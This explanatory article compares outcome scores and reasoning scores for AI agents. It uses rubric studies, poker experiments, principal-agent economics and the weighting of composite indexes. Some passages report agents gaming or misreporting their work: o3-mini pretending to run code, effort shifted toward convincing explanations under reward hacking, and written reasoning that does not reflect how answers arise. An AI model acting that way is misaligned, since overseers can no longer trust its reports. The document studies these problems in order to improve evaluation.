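# Scoring AI agents on reasoning quality and on outcomes, and when the two scores diverge

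## What a reasoning score and an outcome score each measure

An AI agent is a language model that takes a series of actions to complete a task, often with tools such as a search engine or a database. Developers and researchers test agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, and can score each attempt in two ways. An outcome score measures the end result, such as whether an answer is correct, whether software passes its tests, or how much money the agent won. A reasoning score rates how well the agent appeared to think along the way. A judge, either a person or a second language model, assigns the reasoning score, usually using a rubric, which is a written list of criteria with points or weights. The two scores can disagree because an agent can reason well and still fail, or reason badly and succeed.

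Both scores draw on the trajectory, which is the full record of what the agent saw, wrote and did in one run, and on the state of the world when the run ends. What the agent reports can differ from that final state. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent tells the customer that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database.

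A trivia question illustrates both scores. In *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems*, Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026) asked three agents how many points drivers older than 28 scored in total in the Formula 1 race after the one where Kimi Räikkönen told his team to leave him alone. An agent has to identify the first race (Abu Dhabi, 2012), find the next one (the United States Grand Prix), fetch the results, look up the ages of the ten drivers who scored, and add up the points of the five who were older than 28, which gives 46.

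The outcome check for this task has two items: whether the agent answered 46, and whether it gave a single whole number. The rubric has twelve yes-or-no items about the steps leading to the answer, such as whether the agent searched for the season's calendar, whether it named the right race, and whether it used a code interpreter for the final sum. A language model reads the whole trajectory and answers each item, and the score is the weighted share of yes answers.

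| Agent | Rubric score (of 100) | Answer | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 97 | Wrong | Did not pick out the right drivers |
| GPT-4.1 | 84 | Right | Added the points without the code interpreter |
| o3-mini | 25 | Wrong | Never checked the calendar, invented the next race, only pretended to run code |

A failed run received the highest rubric score, partly because of how the rubric weighted mistakes. GPT-4.1 lost 16 points for skipping the code interpreter, while GPT-4.1-mini lost 3 for the mistake that ruined its answer. The rubric's purpose also helps explain the result.

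### Three things that go by the name of reasoning quality

The 97 measures compliance with a required procedure. Gritta and colleagues wanted to measure this because in medicine or finance a skipped check can matter even when the answer is right. Anthropic's guide gives a similar example of a support agent handling a refund. One grader checks the database to confirm that the refund went through, another confirms that the agent verified the customer's identity first, and a rubric covers whether the agent explained the resolution clearly. An agent can verify the customer's identity with little or no real reasoning, and an agent that reasons well can still forget to do it.

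A decision is sound if it was a good one given what the agent knew when it made it, whatever happened next. To score soundness directly, an evaluator needs a standard that does not depend on the result, and card games supply one. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had language models play Texas Hold'em poker and compared every decision with two numbers, equity and pot odds. Equity is, roughly, the player's chance of winning the pot. Pot odds are the share of the final pot that the player must put in to stay in the hand. If a player must put in 10 chips toward a final pot of 60, the pot odds are one sixth. A player should fold when equity is below the pot odds and raise when it is well above them. Wang estimated equity by simulating 500 random deals, so the standard is the same whether or not the player goes on to win the hand.

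In one hand, the agent put its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167, and wrote out a rule under which it should raise. It then only called, citing its hand's marginal strength. Calling may have been a reasonable play, since Wang's rule is a rough threshold and not optimal poker, but it did not follow from what the agent had just written.

A judge can also rate an agent's written explanation of its thinking for clarity, completeness, plausibility, or signs of self-checking. Most reasoning scores start from this text because it is what the judge can see. Where no standard like poker equity exists, the judge has to infer from the text whether the reasoning is sound.

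Checking whether an agent's action matches its stated decision doesn't catch errors in how it reached that decision, and Wang's data show two kinds of these errors. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, contradicted its stated decision only 0.7 percent of the time. (A cruder method, which guessed the decision from phrases in the text, gave a figure of 26 percent, but nearly all of those cases were misreadings.) Yet in 218 of 1,928 decisions, about 11 percent, the model started from plausible numbers and a correct rule, then announced a decision that contradicted them. Slightly more of its errors came from the previous step, where it misjudged its equity by more than 0.15 and so reasoned from a bad estimate.

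### Whether the written reasoning produced the action

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. The model can therefore write down an intermediate result and then use it to reach an answer. But it may also be almost certain to give a particular answer before it writes the first line, in which case the written reasoning did not cause the answer. Researchers call written reasoning faithful when it reflects what led to the answer or action.

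In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured how much each step of a model's reasoning mattered. They cut the text off before and after a step, let the model finish 50 times from each point, and counted how often it reached its original final answer. The change between the two counts is the step's importance. In one solution to a geometry problem, the model wrote two similar passages about whether it had made an error. The first did not change the chance of reaching the final answer. The second, in which the model found a wrong sign in a point's position, raised that chance from about 52 percent to about 94 percent.

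Model judges were poor at telling such steps apart. The steps that mattered were rare, around 2 percent of the total in the main test, and the best judge without special training scored about one ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Judges trained for the task did much better on solutions that ended in a wrong answer, but remained weak on correct ones. The experiments used small models from the Qwen family, mostly on mathematics. Du and colleagues also point out that a step can be logically necessary and still have no measured importance, because the model would have got there from any starting point. A low importance score therefore doesn't prove that a step was for show. But the result weakens the assumption that a reader can tell from the text which parts of it affected the answer.

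Other experiments suggest that how closely written reasoning reflects the way a model reaches its answer depends on the task. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, could read two large models' final answers from their internal activations well before the written reasoning revealed them, especially on easy recall questions. The reasoning looked more genuine on hard questions with several steps. Written reasoning also clearly steered an agent's actions in a task that required it to keep track of changes. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, gave small agents files to move while background events locked and unlocked them. Without written reasoning, one model aimed 22.8 percent of its attempted moves and deletions at locked files, compared with about 2 percent when it wrote out its reasoning. When the experimenters swapped in reasoning written for a history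 that differed in the setting of one lock, the agent followed the swapped text even though it contradicted the agent's own history.

An agent's written reasoning sometimes causes its action and sometimes only describes it, and the judge scoring the reasoning usually cannot tell which.

### Sound and unsound reasoning, good and bad results

Take "reasoning" in the sense of soundness, and cross it with the result. Suppose someone offers an agent a bet that wins 100 with probability 0.6 and loses 100 otherwise. The agent knows the odds and can afford the loss. On average the bet is worth

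0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = +20,

so accepting is sound. It still loses four times in ten. Taking the other side of the same bet is worth −20 on average, and wins four times in ten.

| | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound reasoning** | The agent finds the right race and the right drivers, and answers 46. | The agent accepts the bet worth +20 and loses 100. |
| **Unsound reasoning** | The agent takes the side worth −20 and wins 100. | The agent invents the next race and gives a wrong total. |

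Cases in the lower left cell also occur outside gambling. Gritta and colleagues note that agents can reach a correct conclusion through flawed reasoning or through errors that happen to cancel out. They also saw agents take an answer from a picture's caption without analyzing the picture, or compute a number without the calculator. These last two cases break procedure, but the reasoning may still be sound, since reading the caption may be a good way to find the answer.

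GPT-4.1-mini's run belongs at the lower right despite its compliance score of 97. The drivers' ages were on record, and the model made a mistake with them. Its failure therefore wasn't bad luck like the bettor's, although a high compliance score next to a wrong answer can look that way.

An outcome check determines a run's column, but determining its row requires a standard for sound reasoning. For the bet, that standard is one line of arithmetic. No such calculation exists for most of the work people want from agents, so a judge has to decide from the trajectory whether the reasoning was sound, and judges sometimes get this wrong.

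### Why evaluators turned to rubrics

Rubrics take a great deal of expert time to write, and people use them partly because outcome checks are often unavailable or uninformative. On hard tasks success is rare, and under pass-or-fail marking an agent that did everything except place the last order gets the same mark as one that never opened the file. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 tasks in an electronic health record system, with an average of 27 tool calls per task. The best agent, GPT-5.5, completed 46 percent. The benchmark therefore splits the tasks into 670 checkpoints. For some, code checks the records to see whether the agent ordered the right drug at the right dose; for others, a model judge marks the clinical reasoning as pass, partial or fail.

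Results also vary between runs. GPT-5.5 succeeded in all three runs on only 28 percent of the tasks. If it had the same 46 percent chance of success on every task, it would have succeeded three times in a row on about 10 percent of them, so it evidently completed some tasks reliably and others inconsistently. For the inconsistent tasks, a single pass or fail is weak evidence of the model's ability.

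Some results arrive too late to use in a score, and others can't be checked by a program. Medical advice matters for what happens to the patient, but a benchmark has to be scored before that is known. A research report has no single correct version for a program to compare it with, and, according to Anthropic's guide, experts may disagree on whether it is comprehensive. Two widely cited benchmarks, HealthBench for medical conversations and ResearchRubrics for research reports, handle both problems by having people write down in advance what a good response contains.

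According to the comparison in *ClinConsensus* (2026), a later Chinese medical benchmark, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for the 5,000 conversations in OpenAI's HealthBench, with a median of 11 per conversation. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) explain in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* that each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and that a language model judges whether the response meets it. The score is the total points for the criteria met divided by the sum of all the positive points, with anything below 0 counted as 0.

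One of their examples concerns a patient with hemophilia who keeps bleeding after treatment while their blood pressure falls. The criteria are:

- the response tells the user to call for emergency help in the first sentence or two (+10);
- it fails to direct the user to emergency help (−10);
- it mentions fluid resuscitation (+7);
- it gives a specific dose for replacing the missing clotting factor (+8).

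The response under test mentioned fluids, gave no dose and did not tell the user to call for help. Its total is 7 − 10 = −3 out of a possible 25, which becomes 0. If the same response had opened by telling the user to call for help, it would have scored 17 of 25, or 0.68. The physicians who wrote these rubrics evidently meant that one omission to outweigh the rest. Applying such criteria still takes judgment. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that in 22.5 percent of cases, physicians disagreed on whether a response met a criterion.

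*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) works in much the same way. It pairs 101 research requests with 2,593 human-written criteria, weighted from −5 to +5. Criteria weighted 4 or 5 in either direction are mandatory, and the rest are optional. Some criteria cover what the user explicitly asked for, such as a clear recommendation between two products. Others cover what an informed reader would expect anyway, such as side effects in an account of a medical treatment, or a synthesis of sources instead of a list. The judge can also award half credit. A report that fully meets a +5 criterion, half meets a +3 and commits a fault worth −2 scores (5 + 1.5 − 2) / (5 + 3), or about 0.56.

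HealthBench grades only a reply and ResearchRubrics only a finished report, not the steps the agent took, so they can credit reasoning only if it appears in that text. Rubrics can cover the whole trajectory, as the Formula 1 checklist does, but then the judge has far more to read. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a collection for testing judges in which research reports average about 7,000 tokens and coding agents' trajectories about 49,000.

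Some designers deliberately leave process out of the rubric. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), a benchmark built on patient records, requires each criterion to describe an outcome or a clinical goal, never a tool call or a step. When a conclusion is debatable, however, the criterion should check the reasoning instead.

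## When judging the decision tells more than judging the result

Results depend partly on luck, so evaluators have a reason to score reasoning even when they have a good outcome check. Suppose one agent always takes the good side of bets like the earlier one, with its 60 percent chance of winning, and another always takes the bad side. If evaluators compare only winnings, each agent needs to place about 40 bets before the first has a 95 percent chance of being ahead. If they check which side each agent chose, they can tell the two apart after one bet.

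### The informativeness principle

Economists worked out the general form of this argument in the 1970s, while studying how to pay people whose work an employer cannot watch. Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, modeled a worker who chooses how hard to work and an employer who sees only the payoff, which depends on effort and chance. Pay tied to the payoff exposes the worker to risks they cannot control, while a flat wage gives them no reason to make an effort. Holmström asked when information beyond the payoff would allow a contract that is better for both.

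The answer, now called the informativeness principle, is that a second signal is valuable if and only if it carries information about the worker's action that the payoff does not. Write x for the payoff, y for the second signal, a for the action, and f for the joint probability of x and y given a. The signal is worthless when

f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) × h(x; a).

The action a appears only in h, which does not contain the signal y, so once the employer knows x, y adds no information about a. When f cannot be factored this way, y has some value however noisy it is, provided it costs nothing to collect.

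In one of Holmström's examples, a machine can break down because of a part the repairman maintains or a part he has no control over. Knowing which part failed improves the contract, and for the same running time the repairman should earn more if the failure was outside his control. The principle also identifies facts that deserve no weight. *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström's Nobel lecture (2016), considers insurance against break-ins. If a householder's precautions affect whether a break-in happens but not how much damage it causes, the insurer should charge a fixed deductible and cover the rest of the loss. The size of the loss matters a great deal to the householder, but it is no evidence about the precautions.

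The lecture distinguishes signals that are informative about the action itself from those that are informative about the luck that affected the result. An AI agent's trajectory contains both kinds. A search for the racing calendar is evidence about the agent's conduct, while an error page returned by a website is evidence about luck. An evaluator who discards runs spoiled by such errors is already applying the principle without scoring any reasoning.

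Holmström's theorem shows that an informative signal has positive value, but not how much. He also notes that such a signal may not help if the contract must take a restricted form, such as a straight-line formula. A composite score with fixed weights is restricted in this way. The proof also relies on a mathematical shortcut, the first-order approach. *The Informativeness Principle Without the First-Order Approach* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, 2018) does not assume that this shortcut is valid. A more serious difficulty for evaluators is that the employer in Holmström's model knows f, and therefore knows exactly how the signal behaves at every level of effort, whereas few evaluators know this about their judge.

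### How much weight each score deserves

A simple measurement model supplies the weights that the theorem leaves out. Suppose an agent has a skill level s, and that both scores measure it on the same scale with some random error:

outcome score = s + e

reasoning score = s + u

Let both errors average zero and be independent of each other. Call their variances (the average squared error) V₁ for the outcome score and V₂ for the reasoning score. An evaluator who gives the outcome a weight of w and the reasoning a weight of 1 − w can expect a squared error of

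w²V₁ + (1 − w)²V₂.

This is smallest where its derivative with respect to w is zero, which happens when wV₁ = (1 − w)V₂. Solving for w gives

w = (1/V₁) / (1/V₁ + 1/V₂).

Statisticians call one over the variance the precision of a measurement. The best weight for each score is therefore proportional to its precision.

Suppose luck typically moves the outcome score by 10 points in a single run, while the judge's inconsistency moves the reasoning score by 2. The variances are then 100 and 4. If each score is weighted by the inverse of its variance, the outcome should get about 4 percent of the weight and the reasoning about 96 percent. The combined score has an expected squared error of 3.85, compared with 4 for the reasoning score alone and 100 for the outcome alone. It would take 25 outcome-scored runs to match the accuracy of one reasoning score.

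### An error that more runs do not remove

The case for the reasoning score looks overwhelming in that example because the model treats each run's error as independent. But a judge can make the same error across all of an agent's runs. If the judge overrates fluent writing, an agent that writes fluently gains the same undeserved points every time.

Add a term b for this agent-specific error, so that the reasoning score in each run is s + b + u. The value of b differs from one agent to the next but stays the same across an agent's runs. Let its typical size be 1 point, which is half the judge's ordinary noise and a tenth of the luck in the outcome. After n runs, the squared errors of the two averages are

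outcome: 100/n

reasoning: 1 + 4/n.

The 4/n term shrinks as runs accumulate, but the constant term of 1 does not. The two errors are equal when 100/n = 1 + 4/n, which gives n = 96. Beyond 96 runs, the outcome average alone is more accurate than the reasoning average alone.

| Runs | Squared error, outcome alone | Squared error, reasoning alone | Best weight on reasoning | Squared error, best combination |
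|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5 | 95% | 4.76 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.40 | 88% | 1.23 |
| 96 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 50% | 0.52 |
| 400 | 0.25 | 1.01 | 20% | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 9% | 0.09 |

The reasoning score always remains somewhat useful here, but its weight has to fall as the number of runs grows. A benchmark that always weights the two scores equally would have a squared error of 0.25 + 26/n over n runs. After 296 runs, that error is larger than it would be if the benchmark ignored the reasoning score.

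The crossing point equals (V₁ − V₂)/b², so it is very sensitive to b, the agent-specific error, which is the number evaluators are least likely to know. The crossing point is 24 runs if b is 2 points and 384 runs if b is half a point.

Small errors of this kind matter most when agents are close in ability. Suppose one agent is truly 1 point better than another and the errors follow a bell curve. Even with unlimited runs, the reasoning score would rank the worse agent first 24 percent of the time. With 400 runs per agent, the outcome score would do so about 8 percent of the time.

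Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found this plateau in language models that compare pairs of answers, in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* They built sets of 30 answers from true and false statements, so they knew each answer's quality, and padded some with authoritative-sounding clauses that added no content. They then ranked the answers by how often a judge preferred them. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, as the judge, the ranking recovered only half of the five best answers, even after every pair had been compared in both orders. More comparisons could not help, because the ranking was converging on quality plus a bonus for elaboration.

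The judge's verdicts alone are not enough to determine the size of that bonus. An answer of quality 3 with no bonus wins exactly as often as an answer of quality 2 with a bonus of 1, and Xu and colleagues confirmed that 26 times as many comparisons did not help tell the two apart. Writing the same content in both styles did work, because any difference in the verdicts then had to come from style. Checking the correction against a small set of trusted labels also worked.

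Xu and colleagues found a strong bias toward elaboration in five inexpensive judges and little or none in most of the stronger ones, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8, although they tested the stronger judges on only one to three sets of answers each. Short lists of facts are also much easier to judge than an agent's trajectory. Correcting for style can make judgments worse. In a collection of machine-written summaries with human quality scores, longer summaries tended to be better, and when scores were adjusted for length, the share of the best summaries recovered fell from 52 to 43 percent.

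Yes-or-no rubric items can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a plain-spoken agent and a fluent one each reason soundly in 60 percent of runs. The judge recognizes sound reasoning 90 percent of the time for both, but it mistakes unsound reasoning for sound 20 percent of the time for the plain-spoken agent and 40 percent for the fluent one. The plain-spoken agent scores 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 62 percent, and the fluent one scores 70 percent. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes accounting for a judge's rates of correct and false acceptance in the estimate. But applying the plain-spoken agent's rates to both agents would give corrected scores of 60 and 71 percent, which widens the gap. This case requires the method's extension, which lets the rates vary between groups of outputs.

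### When developers reward the score

The calculations above assume that the agent's behavior stays the same. But scoring can change that behavior, because developers also use scores to decide which behavior to reinforce in training and which version of an agent to keep.

Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied the human version of the problem. Their leading example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Teachers can put effort into the basic skills that the tests measure or into curiosity and creative thinking, which go unmeasured. With a bonus for test scores, each hour spent on curiosity and creative thinking costs the teacher bonus money.

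The best bonus is a fraction whose numerator is

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂/C₂₂),

where B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on the tested and untested skills. C₁₂ measures how much effort on one makes effort on the other costlier, and C₂₂ how quickly effort on the untested skills becomes costlier by itself. Let B₁ and B₂ both be 10. If the two kinds of teaching don't interfere with each other, C₁₂ is zero and the numerator is 10. If they compete hour for hour, the ratio is 1, the numerator is zero, and the best bonus is none at all, however accurate the test. If they support each other, with a ratio of −0.5, the numerator rises to 15.

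Holmström and Milgrom also prove that a flat wage can be the best contract for a home contractor when the owner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not the contractor's attention to detail. In their model, the job is worthless without some attention to detail, and the contractor is willing to do a certain amount of work for a flat wage and doesn't mind how to divide the time. Any bonus for finishing on time, however small, would draw all of the contractor's effort to speed and make the job worthless.

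This argument can favor reasoning scores or count against them. For a coding agent, passing the tests is easy to measure, and rewarding only that can draw effort away from anything the tests miss, such as readable code or care with a user's files. Scoring the process is one way to restore that effort. But a judge can see an explanation more easily than whether the decision was sound, so a reasoning score can end up rewarding good explanations. In his lecture, Holmström treats manipulation as an extreme case, in which a second activity raises the measured score but produces nothing the employer values. His example is the Wells Fargo branch managers who met sales targets by opening accounts without their customers' knowledge.

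Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the model to AI agents. Each quality of the agent's work has a true value and an evaluation weight, which is zero if the evaluation doesn't cover it. A parameter between 0 and 1 sets how far the agent responds to the evaluation instead of to the true values. For example, the work might have three qualities, each with a true value of 1: a correct result, a convincing explanation, and checking for side effects. If their evaluation weights are 1.2, 3 and 0, and the agent responds equally to the evaluation and to the true values, it behaves as if the three were worth 1.1, 2.0 and 0.5. If quality grows with the square root of effort, the agent puts 22 percent of its effort into the result, 73 percent into the explanation and 5 percent into side effects, compared with an ideal of a third each.

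In this example, the agent shifts effort away from getting the correct result, even though the evaluation weights that result above its true value. Wang and Huang state that an overweighted quality always attracts too much effort, but the example shows that it can lose effort to one that is overweighted even more. Their main conclusion, that agents neglect whatever the evaluation omits, does follow from their assumptions. They add that evaluations should omit more as agents gain tools, because an evaluator has to check how the tools work together as well as how the agent uses each one, and the number of pairs rises from 45 with ten tools to 190 with twenty.

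The assumption most open to question is that all effort spent on one quality is lost to the others, because reasoning and results often support each other. The file-moving agents, for example, attempted far fewer forbidden actions when they wrote out their reasoning. When reasoning and results support each other, C₁₂ is negative in Holmström and Milgrom's terms, and rewarding one task helps the other. This relationship can change during training. Early on, an agent may have no better way to raise its reasoning score than to reason better, but later it may find that confident wording works as well. Experiments that train models directly against a rubric can show when this happens.

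### Conditions for a useful reasoning score

A reasoning score adds information when it separates good decisions from bad ones among runs with the same result. In poker, for example, two players can lose the same amount, one after a good call and the other after a bad one. The score adds the most when luck plays a big part and runs are scarce, as with long and expensive tasks, and when the judge's agent-specific error is small compared with the gaps between the agents.

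Sometimes the evaluator wants to measure the conduct itself, such as whether the agent verifies a customer's identity before issuing a refund. In that case only a check of the process is relevant, and the crossing point at 96 runs doesn't apply.

The reasoning score adds only error when, among runs with the same result, it varies with the agent's style and not with its decisions. It also adds nothing when the judge bases it entirely on the result, an extreme form of what psychologists call outcome bias. A milder bias still adds error. If the score moves by 0.3 points for every point of luck in the outcome, its variance in a single run rises from 4 to 13 in the example without agent-specific error, and the same luck enters the composite twice. Hiding the result from the judge removes the most direct source of this error, although the judge can often infer the result from the trajectory.

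An evaluator with enough agents and runs can test directly whether reasoning scores add information beyond outcomes. The evaluator splits each agent's runs into two batches, then checks whether the first batch's reasoning and outcome scores together predict the second batch's outcomes better than the first batch's outcome scores alone. If the more capable agents also write more fluently, a judge that rewards only fluency will pass this test, so the evaluator should compare agents with similar styles or use trajectories rewritten in a single style.

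## How the weights in a composite score hide a trade-off

Evaluators who have both an outcome score and a reasoning score usually combine them into one number, so that they can rank agents. The most common method is a weighted average. If an agent's scores on k criteria are x₁ to xₖ, and the weights w₁ to wₖ add up to 1, its composite score is

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ.

Rubrics that assign points work the same way, because each criterion's share of the total points acts as its weight. *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, uses a rubric of this kind.

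Under this formula, points gained on one criterion make up for points lost on another, which specialists call compensation. The ratio of the two weights sets the exchange rate. If outcome has a weight of 0.6 and reasoning 0.4, an agent that loses one point on outcome must gain 1.5 points on reasoning to keep the same composite score. This rate is the same whether the agent succeeds at 90 percent of its tasks or 10 percent.

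According to the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide for people who build country rankings, designers usually choose weights to express importance, although in a weighted average the weights determine how large a gain on one measure offsets a loss on another. An expert who gives outcome 60 points out of 100 and reasoning the other 40, because outcome matters more, has also agreed that one point gained on outcome makes up for 1.5 points lost on reasoning, probably without having considered it.

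The precision weights in the previous section apply when both scores measure the same skill and the only question is how noisy each one is. If an evaluator values success and sound reasoning separately, those weights don't determine how much of one to trade for the other, and choosing weights is a value judgment. Even equal weights are a value judgment, and the OECD notes that they can disguise the lack of any basis for choosing.

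### A lower success rate and a higher rank

Suppose agent A has an outcome score of 0.60 and a reasoning score of 0.90, while agent B scores 0.70 on both. If outcome has weight w and reasoning 1 − w, the composites are

A: 0.60w + 0.90(1 − w) = 0.90 − 0.30w

B: 0.70w + 0.70(1 − w) = 0.70.

A scores higher than B whenever the outcome weight w is below two thirds. With equal weights, A leads by 0.75 to 0.70, although it succeeds ten fewer times in a hundred. With an outcome weight of 0.8, B leads by 0.70 to 0.66.

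A scores 20 points higher on reasoning but 10 points lower on outcomes. Some evaluators would still rank A first, for example if they expect unsound reasoning to cause worse failures later. But someone who sees only the composite scores, 0.75 and 0.70, cannot tell that A did worse on outcomes.

Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, propose a strict test for such cases, in which a rubric supports a winner only if every weighting it permits gives the same winner. A's score minus B's is 0.20 − 0.30w, where w is the outcome weight. If the evaluators agree only that w should be between 0.4 and 0.6, the difference ranges from +0.08 to +0.02, and A wins. If they agree on a range from 0.5 to 0.8, the difference ranges from +0.05 to −0.04, and there is no winner. Checking the two ends of the range is enough because the difference is linear in w.

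Many rubrics list criteria without weights, so the judge has to decide how to trade one criterion against another to reach an overall verdict. Pan and colleagues tested six small and mid-sized open models on 1,345 pairs of responses in which each response was better on at least one criterion. They told the models which response was better on each criterion, prohibited them from inventing weights or counting criteria, and instructed them to answer that such pairs were undetermined. The models still named a winner in 9 to 81 percent of the pairs, depending on the model. When a model chose the same response after the experimenters swapped the order, it always chose the one that was better on more criteria, as if it had counted them despite the prohibition.

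Models that reasoned before answering broke the rule in only 2 of 9,720 judgments. However, they can't supply a trade-off that the rubric leaves out. When GPT-6.1-sol, an OpenAI model, compared the response texts under a rubric that stated no trade-off, it picked a winner without declaring the extra assumption in about 30 percent of 400 conflicts.

Judges can also differ widely in these undeclared weights. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), models applied the same rubric to essays from the Thai bar exam. One gave high marks whenever the final answer was correct, however poor the reasoning. Another marked essays down for leaving out the decisive citation, whether or not the answer was right. A judge's overall verdict may not even follow from its own marks on the separate criteria. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*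 (2026) reports that these marks explained 74 percent of the variation in overall verdicts for GPT-4o-mini but only 10 percent for DeepSeek-R1-32B, so no set of weights would come close to describing how DeepSeek-R1-32B reached its verdicts.

### Nominal and effective weight

Even when evaluators declare the weights and a program does the arithmetic, a criterion's influence on the ranking can be very different from its weight. A criterion on which all agents score the same cannot affect their order, whatever its weight. The weight that the designers assign is the nominal weight. The effective weight is the share of the differences between agents' composite scores that the criterion produces. Statisticians calculate it as

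effective weight of criterion i = Cov(wᵢxᵢ, S) / Var(S),

where Var(S) is the variance of the composite across agents, and Cov measures how far the criterion's contribution rises and falls with the composite. These shares add up to 1. If the criteria are uncorrelated, the effective weight simplifies to wᵢ²σᵢ² divided by the sum of the same term for every criterion, where σᵢ is the standard deviation, or spread, of the agents' scores on criterion i.

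Suppose outcome and reasoning have equal weights, and that agents' outcome scores have a spread of 0.02 and their reasoning scores a spread of 0.10. Then

outcome: 0.5² × 0.02² = 0.0001

reasoning: 0.5² × 0.10² = 0.0025.

Outcome scores account for 0.0001 of the composite's variance of 0.0026, or about 4 percent, and reasoning scores account for the other 96 percent. A benchmark with a nominal 50/50 split would therefore rank these agents almost entirely on reasoning. Effective weights can differ from nominal weights even when both scores have the same spread, because the variance formula squares the weights. Nominal weights of 0.8 and 0.2 would then give effective weights of 94 and 6 percent.

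The effective weight of outcome can be negative if the more successful agents tend to get lower reasoning scores. In the example above, a correlation of −0.5 between the two criteria would give outcome an effective weight of −7 percent. Agents with higher composites would then tend to succeed less often, even though half of the nominal weight is on success.

An evaluator can equalize the effective weights by dividing each criterion by its spread, which here amounts to nominal weights of five sixths for outcome and one sixth for reasoning. But this also changes the trade-off, so that one point of outcome now offsets five points of reasoning, a rate nobody chose either. Dividing by the spread can also magnify noise. If each success rate is close to one half and comes from 500 tasks, chance alone produces a spread of about 0.022, so a spread of 0.02 might contain no real differences. A low effective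 weight for outcome isn't always a defect, because when agents succeed equally often, only their reasoning scores can separate them.

Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, looked for such gaps in six well-known indexes. They measured a criterion's influence as the share of the index's variance that would disappear, on average, if that criterion were held fixed. Unlike the effective weight, this measure is never negative and also works for curved relationships, but the shares can add up to more than 1. In the 2009 Human Development Index, a United Nations ranking of countries, the nominal weights ranged from 11 to 33 percent, yet all four components had about the same influence because they were strongly correlated. Paruolo and colleagues call such weights "little more than cosmetic." In the Sustainable Society Index, two components had the same nominal weight, but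 fixing one would have removed about two thirds of the variance and fixing the other about a tenth.

They also calculated the weights that would produce the influence designers had declared. For most of the indexes they tried, some of those weights had to be negative.

### Criteria that count one impression twice

Paruolo and colleagues use the example of a university dean who weights publications, teaching and administration equally to show how correlation changes the effective weights. Suppose all three have the same spread, and that teaching and administration correlate at 0.7 with each other but not with publications. The effective weights are then 23 percent for publications and 39 percent for each of the others. If the criteria were instead an agent's outcome, the soundness of its reasoning and the clarity of its explanation, with the same correlations, the last two would account for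 77 percent of the differences between agents' composite scores, although their nominal weights total 67 percent.

Judges' scores on different criteria often overlap. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) analyzed 12,000 judgments by GPT-4o on five criteria. The scores for correctness, completeness and style all depended heavily on one underlying factor, with loadings (roughly, correlations with that factor) of 0.81, 0.84 and 0.81. Safety had a loading of only 0.10. An evaluator who averages the five scores may therefore be counting one general impression three times.

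Human experts' scores on different criteria also tend to rise and fall together. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (Asthana, Saksena and Sahu, 2026), former consultants graded reports from three agents on data integrity, analytical rigor, relevance, execution and format. Although a senior expert had revised the rubric to remove overlap, the average correlation between criteria was about 0.60, and the correlation between data integrity and execution reached 0.74.

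A high correlation doesn't prove that two criteria are redundant, because an agent that is good at one thing is often good at another. The OECD gives the example of two measures of companies' internet adoption, the share that used the internet and the share that had a website. Their correlation was 0.88, but one could still argue that they measured different things. To test whether a judge's criteria overlap, an evaluator can damage only one quality of a response, for instance by inserting a false figure into a well-written report, and see whether the style score also falls.

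The number of items of each type can also change how much outcome and process count toward the score. The Formula 1 task described earlier had two outcome items and twelve process items. If an evaluator pooled them and weighted each item equally, outcome would have a nominal weight of only 14 percent.

Studies differ on how much the choice of weights matters in practice. In *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026), weights based on a language model's comparisons of the criteria raised agreement with preferences between responses by up to 5.79 percent over equal weights. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) compared several ways of weighting the same criteria and judgments and found no consistent improvement. These results are compatible because weights can change the order of two responses only when the criteria conflict.

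The choice of whose ratings go into a composite score can matter more than the formula that combines them. Pan and colleagues took people's ratings of responses on separate criteria and picked a winner only when one response scored at least as high on every criterion and higher on at least one. The winner contradicted a person's overall preference in 0.6 percent of cases when they used that person's own ratings, compared with 28.8 percent when they used the average of other people's ratings.

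### The choice of scale

Evaluators have to put the criteria on comparable scales before averaging them, since an outcome might be in dollars while a rubric score runs from 0 to 3. *Add or multiply?* (Tofallis, 2014) shows that the choice of scaling method can change which candidate ranks first. In one example, one candidate scores 9 and 3 on two attributes and another scores 1 and 8, with weights of 0.4 and 0.6. Dividing each attribute by its highest value puts the second candidate ahead, by 0.644 to 0.625. Dividing by the attribute's total puts the first ahead, by 0.524 to 0.476. The data and weights are the same in both cases, but the scaling changes the trade-off between the attributes. A point on the second attribute is worth 1.7 points on the first when dividing by the highest value, and 1.36 when dividing by the total.

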